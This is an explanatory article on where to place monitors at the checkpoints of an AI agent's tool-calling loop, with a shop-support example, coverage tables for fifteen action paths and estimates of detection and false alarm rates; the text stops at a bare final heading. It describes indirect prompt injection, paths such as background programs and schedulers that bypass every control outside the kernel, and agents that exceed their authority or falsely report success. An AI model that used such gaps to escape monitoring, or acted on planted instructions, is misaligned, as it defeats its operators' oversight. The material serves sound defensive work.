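# Where to place monitors in an AI agent's loop when checks are limited

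## The agent loop, its four checkpoints and the checking budget

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a mail server. The model reads a request, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until it has an answer. Companies often attach monitors to their agents. A monitor is a rule, a classifier or a second language model that inspects part of the agent's run and can warn, block or pass the case to a person. Each inspection costs money and adds delay, so the company has to choose which parts of the run to inspect. Engineers who place contamination sensors in city water networks have long faced the same kind of choice, and their methods are a natural place to start.

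### One run, from request to answer

Suppose a kitchen appliance shop runs a support agent with two tools, a web search and the shop's database. A customer writes that a kettle has stopped heating, and asks whether the manufacturer has recalled it and whether the shop will refund it. This message is the user input, which is the first checkpoint. A checkpoint is a point in the agent's loop where a monitor can inspect what passes.

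The software around the model passes the message to it, and the model replies with either a final answer, which ends the run, or a proposed tool call. Here the model needs to know which kettle the customer bought, so it proposes a database query with the customer's account number as an argument. The proposed call and its arguments are the tool input, the second checkpoint, where a monitor inspects them before the database receives them. The database returns the kettle's model number, the purchase date and the customer's address. This record is the tool output, the third checkpoint, where a monitor inspects it before the software appends it to the text that the model reads next.

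The loop then repeats. The model proposes a web search for recall notices, which is tool input, and gets back a list of links, which is tool output. It opens the manufacturer's page, looks up the shop's refund rules, and finally writes a reply that contains no tool call. This reply is the model output, the fourth checkpoint and the last chance to withhold anything from the customer.

The run can go wrong at each of these points. The customer may be trying to get details of somebody else's order. The web query may carry the customer's home address to an outside search engine. The recall page may contain text that someone planted to mislead the agent, and the reply may promise a refund the shop does not give.

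Microsoft lets developers attach checks to agents on its Foundry platform at the same four points, which it calls user input, tool call, tool response and output. The research system described in *MAS-Guard* (2026), which guards single agents and teams of agents, checks at all four points and also when a tool registers with the system. The terms for these checks vary. In the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), an "input guardrail" covers whatever enters the agent, including tool results, and an "output guardrail" covers tool calls as well as replies. In OpenAI's developer guide, an input guardrail covers only the user's first message, and an output guardrail covers only the final answer. If a vendor says an agent has input and output guardrails, its tool calls and results may still be unchecked.

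User input and model output each occur once in a run like this one. The two checkpoints between them recur with every tool call.

| Checkpoint | What passes | Checks in a run with ten tool calls | Added delay at 50–100 ms per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's request | 1 | 0.05–0.1 s |
| Tool input | The proposed call and its arguments | 10 | 0.5–1 s |
| Tool output | What the tool returns | 10 | 0.5–1 s |
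| Model output | The final answer | 1 | 0.05–0.1 s |

The delay per check is Microsoft's estimate for Foundry, and the totals assume that the calls run one after another. A monitor at tool input adds ten times as much delay in this run as the same monitor at user input. This comparison doesn't account for text length, which can range from a few words in a search query to thousands on a web page. Cloudflare, which offers guard-model checks on AI traffic, splits long texts into chunks and sends each chunk to the guard model separately, so a single long page can require several checks.

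The four checkpoints are a simplification. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect, and stress that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it is placed. For instance, a tool call may start a background program that keeps running after the call returns, and no check at tool input covers what that program does later. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a monitor for tool calls with a machine-checked proof that its decisions follow a formal policy. In tests on a customer-service benchmark, the agent executed no call that the policy forbids. The monitor still can't catch harmful wording in the agent's reply, because the reply never passes through it.

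### Detection, false alarms and prompt injection

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of runs with a given failure in which the monitor raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The two have to be read together, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG 1.5*, tested a range of models on ATBench, their own collection of complete agent runs, each labelled safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for moderating chat, detected 3.8% of the unsafe runs. The team's own four-billion-parameter monitor detected 80.3%, but about 31% of its alarms were on safe runs. Because the collection is split almost evenly between safe and unsafe runs, this means the monitor flagged roughly 35% of the safe ones. That rate would be hard to manage on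 a real support desk, where nearly all runs are harmless. If one run in a hundred went wrong and the same rates held, staff would see more than forty false alarms for every true one.

*ToolSafe* (2026) may explain why the chat classifier performed poorly. It argues that content moderation monitors struggle with the risks of tool use. For example, such a monitor could miss a call that deletes the wrong customer's record because the call contains no offensive words.

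False alarms also add up over a run. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items will interrupt about 2% of harmless runs if it checks only the two ends. If it checks all four checkpoints of the ten-call run, it makes 22 checks and will interrupt about 20% of harmless runs, assuming its errors are independent.

Much of the interest in tool output comes from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads in order to redirect it. It works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, with no strict boundary between them. The kettle's recall page might contain a line, invisible to a human visitor, that tells the agent to look up the customer's other orders and send them to some address. Real Python's *prompt injection* entry calls this the indirect form, and uses "direct" for malicious instructions that someone enters through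 the model's own interface. The two forms arrive at different checkpoints, so *MAS-Guard* gives them separate monitors, one for user turns and one for tool results. A third monitor, at tool input, checks whether a call that would change something has any support in what the user wanted.

### What follows an alarm

A check can block an action, or it can only warn or record. Under Microsoft's "annotate" setting, the monitor flags the response but lets the text through. Under "annotate and block", an alarm at tool input stops the call, and the agent does nothing more until the user writes again. OpenAI offers a setting between the two that rejects the offending call or result but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. A check can also pause the run. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a support agent tries to cancel an order. The run stops before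 the tool executes, a person approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes.

A blocking check has to finish before the run can continue, so the customer waits for all of it. A check that only records can run alongside the agent or after it. Some checks fall between the two. By default, OpenAI's development kit starts an input check at the same time as the agent, which reduces waiting, but the agent may already have called a tool when the alarm arrives. OpenAI recommends the blocking mode where starting the agent is too expensive or too risky.

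A monitor can also fail to return a result. When this happens on Cloudflare's gateway, a request in a category that the operator has set to "flag" proceeds without evaluation. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI instead advises refusing the action if the review times out. Two operators can therefore get quite different protection from the same monitor at the same checkpoint.

### Why operators do not check everything

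The checking budget is the most money, computation, waiting time or reviewer time that an operator will allow for monitoring one run. Most operators leave it implicit. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) makes it explicit in the loop. Before each check on a proposed action, the program tests whether the run has used up its allowance of checks and revisions, and if so, it returns a preset outcome. A rejection also uses some of the allowance, because the model has to propose another action, which needs its own check.

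The placement question is which monitors, at which checkpoints, catch the most harm within the operator's checking budget.

Fast classifiers may be able to run nearly all of the checks. At Microsoft's 50 to 100 milliseconds each, the 22 checks of the ten-call run add about 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. For Llama Guard 3, a heavier monitor, Cloudflare reports about 500 milliseconds for a typical check, which would add 11 seconds. Monitors that write out an analysis before they judge are slower still. On one benchmark, the four-billion-parameter model of Liu and colleagues produced about 409 tokens (word fragments) per verdict at some 0.02 seconds each, or nearly nine seconds per verdict. A customer might tolerate that delay once, before the reply. Repeated after each of ten tool calls, it would add almost a minute and a half, and long tasks can involve dozens or even hundreds of calls. *ToolSafe* similarly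 argues that two earlier monitors, ShieldAgent and AGrail, are impractical to run at every step because their reasoning is so elaborate.

Liu and colleagues therefore put their monitor only at model output, where it reads the record of the whole run once. They also chose this point because the hooks, the places where a developer can attach code, differ a good deal between agent frameworks, while all the common ones have a point just before the reply. In a small test, this arrangement cut unsafe replies from 9 in 16 to 3 in 16. However, the test included only cases where a check on the reply could still prevent the harm, and the team acknowledges that a check this late cannot undo what earlier tool calls did. In the kettle run, the customer's address would have reached the search engine long before the check. The team recommends adding selective checks around the tools.

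Checking only the two ends is also common because a chatbot without tools has no other checkpoints, and the products started with chatbots. Microsoft still labels its two tool checkpoints a preview, and for plain models it supports only user input and output. In an example from its documentation, an agent has a violence filter only at the two ends, so the filter scans the user's question and the final answer but not what the agent sends to its tools or gets back from them. OpenAI warns developers who need a check around every tool call not to rely on input and output checks alone, and tells them to put the validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

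### The comparison with water pipes

A water utility with a limited number of sensors must decide where to put them, because it can detect a contaminant only where the flow carries it past a sensor. *Sensor Placement for Municipal Water Networks* (Berry, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes how to choose the locations. A simulator runs many possible contaminations and lists, for each, the locations the plume reaches, in order, and the damage done by the time it reaches them. In the paper's illustration, a sensor where the contaminant enters would catch it at a damage of 3, a sensor at a second location at 105, and one at either of two later locations at 224. An instruction planted in the kettle's recall page spreads in a similar way. It enters at tool output, can shape the next tool input, and may appear in the model output. A monitor at user input cannot catch it, however well it detects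 other things, because the instruction enters the loop after that point.

The method can be used outside water networks because it needs only the list of locations and damages for each event. Berry and colleagues mention gas detectors in chemical plants and blog monitoring as other uses. The budget works differently for agents because a utility pays to buy and install a sensor once, while an agent's operator pays for a monitor again at every tool call.

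*AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts sensor placement from factory production lines to teams of agents. In its running example, a team must find which two capitals of ASEAN countries are farthest apart. A web-searching agent returns the wrong pair, a coding agent builds on it, and the error reaches the final reply unless a later stage corrects it. The method fits a statistical model of how such errors pass from stage to stage, then selects a small set of outputs to observe when watching all of them would be unnecessary or take too many resources. Because the method is meant for diagnosis, it favours outputs that help distinguish one source of error from another. In the kettle example, the shop's priority is instead to stop the run before the address is sent outside the shop.

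## What a monitor can see from each checkpoint

To keep the shop's agent from sending the customer's address to a search engine, a monitor has to inspect the search query before it goes out. A check on the user's input is too early because the query doesn't exist yet, and a check on the model's final output is too late because the query has already been sent. The first step in placing monitors is therefore to list the possible positions and work out which failures can be seen at each one in time to stop them.

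### The four checkpoints

A monitor at user input reads the customer's message before the agent has done anything. It can catch a plainly harmful request or a direct prompt injection. In Microsoft's example for this checkpoint, a classifier scans for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), and a flagged message never reaches the model. The monitor can't catch failures that start later, because the agent has not yet written a query, opened the recall page or promised a refund. It may also lack facts about the sender. If a customer asks for the delivery address on order 4417, the message reads the same whether the order is theirs or a neighbour's.

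At tool input, the monitor sees a concrete action before it happens. Microsoft describes an email agent that must not write to people outside the company. Before the mail tool runs, a rule checks the recipient's address and blocks the call if the address is external. This rule needs only the call's arguments, but the safety of other calls depends on what came before. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a Slack access token to post a meeting summary, but the same token becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Microsoft notes that classifiers "often only see isolated text", and the text of the post may look the same in both cases.

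For this reason, the monitor in *ToolSafe* reads the user's request and the history of the run along with the proposed call. It predicts whether the request is harmful, then whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, and finally whether the call is safe. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* reports that monitors on an agent's calls and replies take more time and computation than monitors on incoming text, partly because they have more data to process. Even with the full history, a monitor at tool input can't check what the tool will return.

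Some risks appear only in a tool's output. In another Microsoft example, an agent looks up customer records that each carry a risk tier, such as "vip" or "restricted". A rule at tool output checks the tier, blocks the sensitive records and points to a verified review portal instead. In Microsoft's test, a warning in the agent's prompt reduced violations from 8% to 6%, while the rule reduced them to zero.

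Planted instructions also arrive in tool output. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) lists web pages, issue comments and shared documents among the places where an attacker can leave them. The model has not yet read the output at this checkpoint, so a monitor that removes the instructions also prevents the model from acting on them. But the tool has already run, so the check comes too late if the call itself did the damage, for example by deleting a record or sending out an address.

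The monitor may not know the agent's task either. A line on the recall page asking owners to email their receipt to an address could be an attack or the manufacturer's real refund procedure. *Beyond Pattern Matching* points out that false alarms at this checkpoint silently make the agent less useful. This makes wrong guesses hard to notice afterwards.

At model output, the monitor reads the reply before the customer gets it. It can hold back another customer's details and, if it has the shop's rules, a refund promise that breaks them. Foundry has a "groundedness" control, meant for replies that aren't backed up by their source material, but Microsoft does not yet support it for agents. The tool calls have already run by this point, and the reply may not show what they did. For example, an agent that has sent the customer's address to a search engine can still write an ordinary answer about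 the kettle.

### More checkpoints and more context

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) is an open standard that defines where checks run and what context each one receives. Microsoft's June announcement, *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026), describes five checkpoints: input, language model, state, tool execution and output. The documentation, *Agent Control Specification*, lists eight. Four match the checkpoints above, two come before and after each model call, and two come at the start and end of a session.

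Unlike a monitor at any of the basic four checkpoints, a monitor placed before a model call can read everything the model is about to read, including the descriptions of the available tools. If an attacker tampers with a tool's description, the attack may never appear in a user message or a tool result, so a monitor that checks only those two could miss it.

ACS keeps no memory between checks, so the agent's software has to send it a snapshot at each one. The snapshot can include the user's role, earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data the agent has read and any approvals. With a good snapshot, a rule can distinguish the safe Slack post from the dangerous one. If the developer leaves out the earlier tool calls, the rule can't take them into account. If the software never calls ACS at some point, no check happens there. A runtime error inside ACS is less of a worry because the system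 then denies the action.

A single product may cover only some of the eight points. The open-source software agentgateway (2026) sits on the network between an agent and its models and tools, and covers the four points around model calls and tool calls. It leaves startup, user input, final output and shutdown to other components.

Rules that judge one action at a time also miss harm that builds up over several actions. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges this about the Agent Governance Toolkit, the larger package that includes ACS. The toolkit can stop an agent from deleting a file, but it does not recognize when individually permitted actions form a harmful sequence. For example, if a policy allows an agent to read the customer database and to send messages, the agent could send out what it has read. A developer can use the history in the snapshot to write a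 rule against this sequence, but has to think of the sequence first.

### Settings that leave checkpoints empty

A product may offer a check at every point and still run fewer checks than its user expects. In Microsoft Foundry, a developer can attach a named set of controls, called a guardrail, to a model, an agent or both. Microsoft states that when both have one, the agent's guardrail fully overrides the model's instead of adding to it.

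In the documentation's example, an agent has a violence filter only at the first and last checkpoints, and its model has one there too. The model's filter flags only the most severe content, while the agent's flags even mild content. Only the agent's filter runs, because the agent's guardrail overrides the model's. If a developer replaces the agent's guardrail with one that contains only a prompt injection check at tool output, no violence filter runs anywhere, even though the model's settings still include one.

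If the developer assigns no guardrail to an agent, the agent normally inherits the model's. But according to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, a hosted agent, which runs from a container image that the developer supplies, has no guardrail if the developer omits the setting.

Foundry's checks on tool traffic also work only with tools that support them. Microsoft lists eight kinds that do, including Bing search, Azure Functions and browser automation. The checks have no effect on any other tool, so the shop's database connection could go unchecked even if the same setting covers its web search.

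In OpenAI's development kit, the gaps depend on how agents pass work to one another. OpenAI specifies that input checks run only for the first agent in the chain, and output checks only for the agent that produces the final output. Suppose the shop splits its support desk among three agents. A reception agent reads the customer's message and hands the case to a recall specialist, which passes it to a refunds agent that writes the reply. An input check attached to the refunds agent would never run in this chain, nor would an output check attached to the reception agent. Neither kind of check would run if attached to the recall specialist.

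Tool checks can cover the middle of the chain because they run every time an agent uses their tool, but they work only on function tools, which developers define in their own code. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, they don't cover the company's ready-made tools for web search, file search and running code, or its built-in tools for shell commands, computer use and file patches. Handoffs from one agent to the next also bypass tool checks. So if the recall specialist finds the manufacturer's page with OpenAI's own web search, no tool check runs on the page before the model reads it. The shop could write its own search function and attach a check to it.

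### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Even with the right settings, an agent can act in ways that no tool check sees. The guardscope project of Toyoda and colleagues measures how often this happens for different kinds of control. It concerns the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop and carries out the model's tool calls.

The team drew its 15 action paths from real harnesses, with two AI models proposing and reviewing candidates. A harness can run a tool inside its own process or start a separate program. It can call a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents, over the web or through a local connection. It can also open a network connection directly, delegate to another agent or hand a job to a scheduler. The team then identified eight placements, from no control to a control in the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which programs go through to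 open files, start other programs and use the network.

The table gives the expected outcome for each path and placement, except where the outcome depends on how the operator connects the parts. An action counts as checked if it crosses the point where the control makes its decisions. It counts as prevented if something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and as bypassed if neither happens.

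| Placement | Paths checked, of 15 | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for web-based tool servers | 1 | Content of the calls that pass through it |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1, plus 1 prevented | The same |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 3, plus 1 prevented | The same |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
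| Permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

The simplest gateway checks only one path, which carries calls to web-based tool servers. Calls bypass the gateway when the harness starts a tool server on the same machine and connects to it through a local pipe. The harness's permission checks cover that local path and four others. Adding a gateway to these checks gives the operator more to inspect on the same five paths but doesn't cover a new one. Gateways formed the largest group when the team classified existing products.

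Five paths bypass every placement outside the kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool carries out directly from the harness's own process
- traffic through a local helper program, which may relay it elsewhere
- jobs that the agent submits to a scheduler or similar service
- background programs that keep running after the tool call has returned
- requests that a tool server sends back into the harness

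Adding more gateways or harness checks can't cover these paths, because the actions cross none of them. However good a monitor is, it detects nothing on such a path, which limits its overall detection rate. If 30 out of 100 data leaks happen inside background programs started by innocent-looking commands, a perfect monitor at tool input would catch at most 70.

The first path on the list is open to dispute. The paper's example is the file reading and writing tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the paper, a tool call exists on this path, but the harness has no dispatched call to inspect. However, a harness that asks for permission before such a tool runs can check the request, though not what the tool's code then does.

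### Testing the coverage

To test these predictions, Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed list of 15 actions under each placement. The actions cover only four of the 15 paths: web-based tool calls, tool calls over a local pipe, direct operations from the harness process, and direct network connections. The predictions for the other 11 paths rest on analysis alone.

The team replayed the actions through a real harness without a language model, so that the actions were the same in every run. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine, and the team compared this record with the decisions the control reported. Before each run, they sent one action that the control was supposed to refuse, and continued only if the control refused it. Without this step, a control that had failed to start would look like one with poor coverage.

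Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials. With the harness's permission checks and Microsoft's gateway both running, all seven tool calls went through a check, but the other eight actions took effect without one. The simplest gateway placement gave the same counts on a second, independently written harness, which suggests the result comes from the placement rather than from one harness's code.

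These results measure coverage. A "checked" action may still get the wrong verdict, for example if a misconfigured policy allows a harmful call. The team ran no attacks and did not measure how accurately the controls classified actions.

### The view from the kernel

A kernel monitor can catch actions that a tool call does not reveal. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must run the tests before it commits a change. The agent writes a script that contains the commit command and later runs the script. A monitor that reads only the later call sees a request to run a script. The paper's kernel monitor, also called ActPlane, sees the commit program start and can stop it if the tests have not passed. The paper reports that the monitor slowed agent workloads by 1.9% and the compilation of an operating-system kernel by 8.4%.

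A kernel monitor could in principle cover the 13 paths in the table, but how many it does cover depends on its hooks, the kernel events it watches. When Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, it missed eight of the 15 actions: all seven tool calls and one outgoing network message for which it had no hook. It checked the other seven actions and killed one forbidden process as it started. The harness's permission checks had covered exactly those seven tool calls, so the two together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend this kind of combination.

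The main weakness of monitoring at the kernel is that its records lack context. They may show that a process opened a file, but not which tool call led to it or what the user had asked for. They also include activity from other programs on the same machine. Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this matters. They collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to their coding agents. By their classification, a monitor could enforce about 45% of the rules from operating-system events. Another 38% require reading the contents of files, and 17% concern things like reasoning and writing style.

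Even the rules a kernel monitor could enforce often leave out necessary details. "Run the tests before committing" does not specify which command runs the tests. In ActPlane, the agent works out the details and writes the concrete rule, which the kernel enforces. A compromised agent could write itself useless rules, but it can't weaken the ones the operator loaded before it started.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for securing agents' actions, treats kernel monitoring as a backstop for similar reasons. A kernel monitor can enforce a fixed ban on a file or network address, but it can't determine whether an action fits what the user wanted. *AgentSight* (2025) tries to recover some of that missing context by also intercepting the encrypted traffic between the agent and its model and matching it to the kernel's records.

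In the kettle run, the kernel's records would show the agent connecting to the search engine, as it does whenever a customer asks about a recall, but not the home address in the query. To catch this failure, the shop needs a monitor at tool input and a search tool whose calls that monitor can read.

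## Estimating what each checkpoint would catch

A monitor at tool input can keep the customer's address from reaching the search engine, but some of the shop agent's other failures appear only at other checkpoints. To compare checkpoints across all failures, the shop can build a table. Each row is a failure scenario, meaning one way a run can go wrong, weighted by its share of all failures. Each column is a checkpoint, and each cell holds the detection rate for that failure at that checkpoint.

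### An example table

This example uses invented numbers. It assumes one monitor at each checkpoint and a run with ten tool calls.

| Failure scenario | Weight | User input | Tool input | Tool output | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Injection in a tool output that leads to a harmful call | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Agent exceeds its authority unprompted | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
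| Private data in the answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cost per run | | 1 | 10 | 20 | 1 |

One unit of checking is one check of a short text. Checking tool input takes 10 units because there are ten calls, and checking tool output takes twice as many because web pages and database records are longer. The three zeros under user input are for failures that begin after the customer's message.

A checkpoint's score is the share of all failures that its monitor would catch on its own. To get it, multiply each detection rate by the weight of its row and add up the column:

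- User input: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- Tool input: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.55
- Tool output: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.30
- Model output: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27

A single monitor at tool input would therefore catch 55% of failures. The four scores add up to 1.28, or more than 100% of failures, because some monitors catch the same runs, so the shop can't add scores to value a set of monitors. The scores also count late alarms in full, such as one at model output after a harmful call has already run.

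The cost row should come from whole runs, because a monitor can change how many calls the agent makes. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) timed several monitors that check every tool call on the same set of tasks. Their own monitor, also called StepGuard, made 4.22 checks per task and added 2.5 seconds, while ShieldAgent made 5.86 checks and added 5.25 seconds. One possible reason for the extra checks is that an agent tries again after a monitor blocks a call, so a monitor that blocks too much also creates more calls to check.

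The shop should record a false alarm rate for each column too. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that control a body, such as a robot, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked what the agent perceived and 18.39% when it checked the agent's plan. The paper suggests that the action verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context.

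### Where the weights and rates come from

An operator can take the weights from its own incident records. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) uses a similar approach on test scenarios. It reports which failures were frequent and adds three rule-based checks at tool input, each aimed at one of those failures. But incident records are biased because they contain only the failures that somebody noticed. If the shop has so far filtered only its replies, its records will mostly contain bad replies, and the last row of the table will get too much weight.

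The most direct way to estimate detection rates is to replay past incidents. The operator cuts the log of a run that went wrong at each checkpoint, shows the monitor only what it would have seen at that point, and records whether the monitor raises an alarm. Each log gives one result per checkpoint.

The operator has to label these runs by what the agent did, not by whether an attack was present. Zheng and colleagues did this when they checked 100 recorded runs by hand. In 25 of them, the agent met an attack but did nothing unsafe, so they labelled those runs safe.

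Few operators have enough incidents to fill a table, so researchers also create failures deliberately. Zheng and colleagues built StepGen, which plans a simulated run with exactly one unsafe step at a chosen point. It then keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations, one where the agent refuses the risky action and one where it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. A fourth run uses the same tools for a harmless task. Operators can use these groups of runs to measure detection on the unsafe runs and false alarms on safe runs that closely resemble them.

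Planted failures may still differ from real ones. In one batch of 5,250 groups, only 31% passed StepGen's quality filters, and the language model that wrote the runs also did much of the grading. The mix of failures reflects the designers' choices. Indirect prompt injection accounts for 63% of StepGen's retained records and malicious user instructions for 2%, but these shares are unsuitable as weights for a real support desk.

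Step-level benchmarks save the operator this work. Each test case pairs a proposed action with the history before it and labels the action safe or unsafe. If a benchmark labels only whole runs, a team can add labels for each step. *DreamGuard* (2026) converted four benchmarks this way. A language model proposed a label for each step, and two people independently reviewed the labels.

The table needs catch rates per run, which can differ from rates per step. If a run contains two unsafe calls and a monitor has a 60% chance of catching each, it catches at least one in 84% of such runs, provided its errors are independent. In practice, a monitor that misses the first call may well miss the second for the same reason.

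### One model, two test sets

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, as a monitor on two step-level sets from TS-Bench, the benchmark that *ToolSafe* introduced. Both sets test a monitor at tool input, but they cover different kinds of failure. GPT-5.4 judged 93.9% of the calls correctly in one set and 68.8% in the other.

TS-Bench-Dojo contains 1,220 tool calls from AgentDojo, a simulated environment with tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack. The users' requests are harmless and the tools are ordinary, such as one for sending email. The danger comes from indirect prompt injection. A call counts as unsafe if it serves the attacker's task and changes something in the environment, which makes 352 calls unsafe and 868 safe. The set belongs to the injection row of the example table.

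TS-Bench-Harm contains 416 calls from AgentHarm, 210 unsafe and 206 safe. The danger comes from the user and there are no injections, so the set belongs to the harmful request row. In one case, the user asks the agent to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. In a harmless case with the same tools, the user asks for an educational video about nature. Zheng and colleagues left out another 315 calls with disputed labels. In the politicians case, posting the video is unsafe, but the label for creating it is disputed.

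Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is not a detection rate. But the paper also reports F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. From the two scores and the number of safe and unsafe calls, one can work out the approximate rates:

| Monitor | Test set | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TS-Bench-Dojo | 93.9% | 98% | 8% |
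| GPT-5.4 | TS-Bench-Harm | 68.8% | 100% | 63% |
| StepGuard | TS-Bench-Dojo | 95.7% | 99% | 6% |
| StepGuard | TS-Bench-Harm | 73.8% | 79% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 3 | TS-Bench-Dojo | 73.0% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | TS-Bench-Harm | 82.2% | 82% | 17% |

GPT-5.4 caught nearly all the unsafe calls in both sets. Its accuracy fell to 0.69 on TS-Bench-Harm because it also flagged about 130 of the 206 safe calls. If the shop entered 0.69 in its table as a detection rate, it would underestimate how many unsafe calls the monitor catches and overlook how often the monitor would interrupt honest customers.

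Llama Guard 3 caught most of the calls that served a harmful user but missed five out of six injected calls. *ToolSafe* reports a similar gap for it, with detection rates of 81% and 22% respectively. Accuracy can be a poor measure of what a monitor catches. Qwen3Guard scored 71.1% accuracy on TS-Bench-Dojo without catching a single unsafe call, because 71.1% of the calls in the set are safe.

The detection rate also depends on how disputed calls are labeled. On the full set of AgentHarm calls, GPT-4o's detection rate was 96% when *ToolSafe* counted disputed calls as unsafe and 63% when it counted them as safe. An operator has to decide which actions it wants to stop before it can use either number.

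Neither set can fill the other columns of the table. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniGuard* that a monitor trained on one kind of input often fails on others, even when the underlying harm is the same. They rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases as a user prompt, a reply, a conversation, an agent's run and a run by several agents, then trained a small monitor on these versions. It gained 45 points of F1 on average across three benchmarks with unfamiliar kinds of input. An operator could create test cases the same way, by writing each failure in the form it takes at each checkpoint.

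### Complete runs and partial runs

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the collection on which Liu and colleagues tested their monitor, is unsuitable for most of the table because it does not mark the step at which a run went wrong. It labels each of its 1,000 runs as safe or unsafe as a whole. For the unsafe ones, it adds where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. A monitor that reads a complete run may recognize the failure only from its consequences, which a monitor at tool input would not have seen.

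Such a test can fill at most the model output column, and only for a monitor that reads the whole record of the run. The result also depends on the set-up. GPT-5.4's accuracy on ATBench was 73.7% in Li and colleagues' test and 65.9% in Zheng and colleagues' test, which used a different prompt. The shop should therefore test a monitor with the prompt and settings it plans to use.

ATBench is more helpful for choosing the rows. It has eight categories for the source of a risk, and two of them, tampered tool descriptions and malicious tools, are missing from the example table.

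In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, and marked every risky step. They study failures that happen without an attacker, as in the third row of the example table. In one case, a user agrees to cancel a meeting and then tells the agent not to, but the agent cancels it anyway. The team made most of the risky runs by taking safe simulated runs and planting one to three failures in each. Three reviewers then examined the results, and the team kept only runs that all three accepted. This may have removed ambiguous cases that a real monitor would face.

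Because the steps have labels, Wang and colleagues could also test monitors on partial runs. They cut each of 400 unsafe runs after its first risky action and added 400 partial runs without a failure. Detection fell by about half:

| Model | Detection rate, complete runs | Detection rate, partial runs | False alarm rate, complete runs | False alarm rate, partial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 40.25% | 24% | 6.5% |
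| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 45% | 40% | 13% |

The false alarm rates fell as well, so part of the drop may be because the models flag short records less readily. A complete run also shows what happened next and may contain a second failure. An operator that put the complete-run figure in the tool input column would expect about twice as many catches as it would get.

Only tests on partial runs can fill the columns before model output, and the operator still has to sort the cases by checkpoint. Some of the risky steps in HINTBench are tool calls, which a monitor at tool input could inspect. Others are messages, which belong under model output, such as an agent telling the user that an email was sent when the mail server had returned an error. The tests are also offline, so they don't measure whether an alarm would have stopped the damage.

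### How many test cases a rate needs

If a monitor catches 40 of 50 test runs, its measured detection rate is 80%, but another 50 runs would probably give a somewhat different rate. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 80%, this is about 11 percentage points with 50 cases and 3.5 points with 500. To halve the margin, the operator needs four times as many cases.

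The test sets closest to real incidents are often the smallest. HINTBench includes 30 risky runs that Wang and colleagues reconstructed from failure patterns in a company's safety audits, six in each of five categories. Several models caught all six runs in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized, but a monitor that detects 60% of such runs on average would also catch all six about once in 20 tests. Wang and colleagues treat the 30 runs as a supplement and do not rely on them to rank models.

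Large test sets can be less informative than their size suggests. The 1,220 calls in TS-Bench-Dojo come from an environment with 97 user tasks and 27 attack goals, so many of the calls are variations on the same situation. The formula assumes independent cases, so its margin would be too small here. Repeating the test on the same calls doesn't fix this. Zheng and colleagues did so three times in their step-level tests, and the scores varied by less than one point.

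In the example table, the error matters for some comparisons but not others. Suppose the shop measures every nonzero rate on 50 separate runs and knows the weights exactly. Tool input leads tool output by 0.25, with a margin of error of about 0.09, so it is clearly ahead. The gap between tool output and model output is 0.03, with a margin of about 0.08, so the shop can't tell which is better. With 500 runs per rate, that margin shrinks to about 0.025, which is barely small enough to separate them.

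### Changing the weights

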